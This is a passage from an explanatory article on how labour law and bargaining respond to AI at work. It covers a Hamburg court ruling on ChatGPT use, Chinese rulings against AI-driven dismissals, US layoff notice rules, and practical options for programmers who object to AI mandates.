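But a council has no general right to keep AI out. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. Use was voluntary, and employees used private accounts through a web browser, so the employer had no access to the records and couldn't use them to monitor anyone. A council can't veto job cuts either, but if they are large enough, it can usually force the employer to agree a "social plan" that compensates the people who lose out.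 Many smaller German firms have no council because nobody has organised an election.

### Dismissals that courts have overturned

Two Chinese cases involved employers who dismissed someone because AI could do the work. In the first, which the Beijing authorities published in December 2025, a company automated a map data collector's job and dismissed him. Chinese law allows dismissal when a major change in circumstances makes a contract impossible to carry out. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's business choice, not a change of that kind, so the dismissal was illegal.

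A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case published in April 2026. A company had used AI to take over the work of a quality-assurance supervisor earning 25,000 yuan a month and offered him another post at 15,000. He refused, and it dismissed him. The court found the dismissal unlawful and did not consider an offer with a 40% pay cut reasonable.

Both rulings still allow companies to automate, and a company can negotiate, retrain people or offer them comparable work. But the rulings raise the cost of automating by dismissing people, because an unlawfully dismissed employee in China can claim twice the normal severance. Normal severance is usually a month's pay for each year of service, so someone with ten years at a company could get 20 months' pay instead of ten. Chinese courts aren't bound by earlier cases as American courts are, though the authorities publish cases like these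 to guide others.

American law offers much less. Employers with at least 100 staff must generally give 60 days' notice of a layoff, but only if it affects at least 50 people at one site. That rule wouldn't entitle the twenty payroll clerks in the earlier example to notice, or the programmer replaced by a coding agent. Federal law doesn't require severance pay for any of them.

### Choosing a means that fits the complaint

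Objections often fail because the method can't achieve what the objectors want. Programmers overwhelmed by review would gain little from writing to the chief executive about the future of work, while a limit on the size of changes and a right to send work back could help within a week. A ban on AI would also help them, but they would lose useful changes along with careless ones and have to guess who was breaking the ban.

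Mandatory use is different because the team didn't impose it and can't end it. Someone has to bargain with whoever set the target, ideally for a specific term such as time to learn, a right to decline with reasons, or a ban on using individual token counts in appraisals. A group of five can ask for these terms informally. To make them last through a change of manager, programmers need a contract or, in Germany, an agreement between the employer and the works council.

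Bargaining with one employer does less for people worried about losing their jobs, since a company that agrees to keep its programmers may lose customers to one that doesn't. Laws on notice, severance and retraining also apply to the company's domestic rivals, and they can protect junior staff and contractors who have no bargaining power. These laws can't help beginners who never get hired, but paid training places or subsidies for employers who take them on could.

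Lost enjoyment is the hardest objection to write into a rule, because programmers enjoy different tasks. A manager can let people swap tasks, and a team can reserve some for those who want to do them by hand. If neither is willing, a programmer's best remedy is usually to change jobs, and it is better to look while some employers still let programmers choose their tools.
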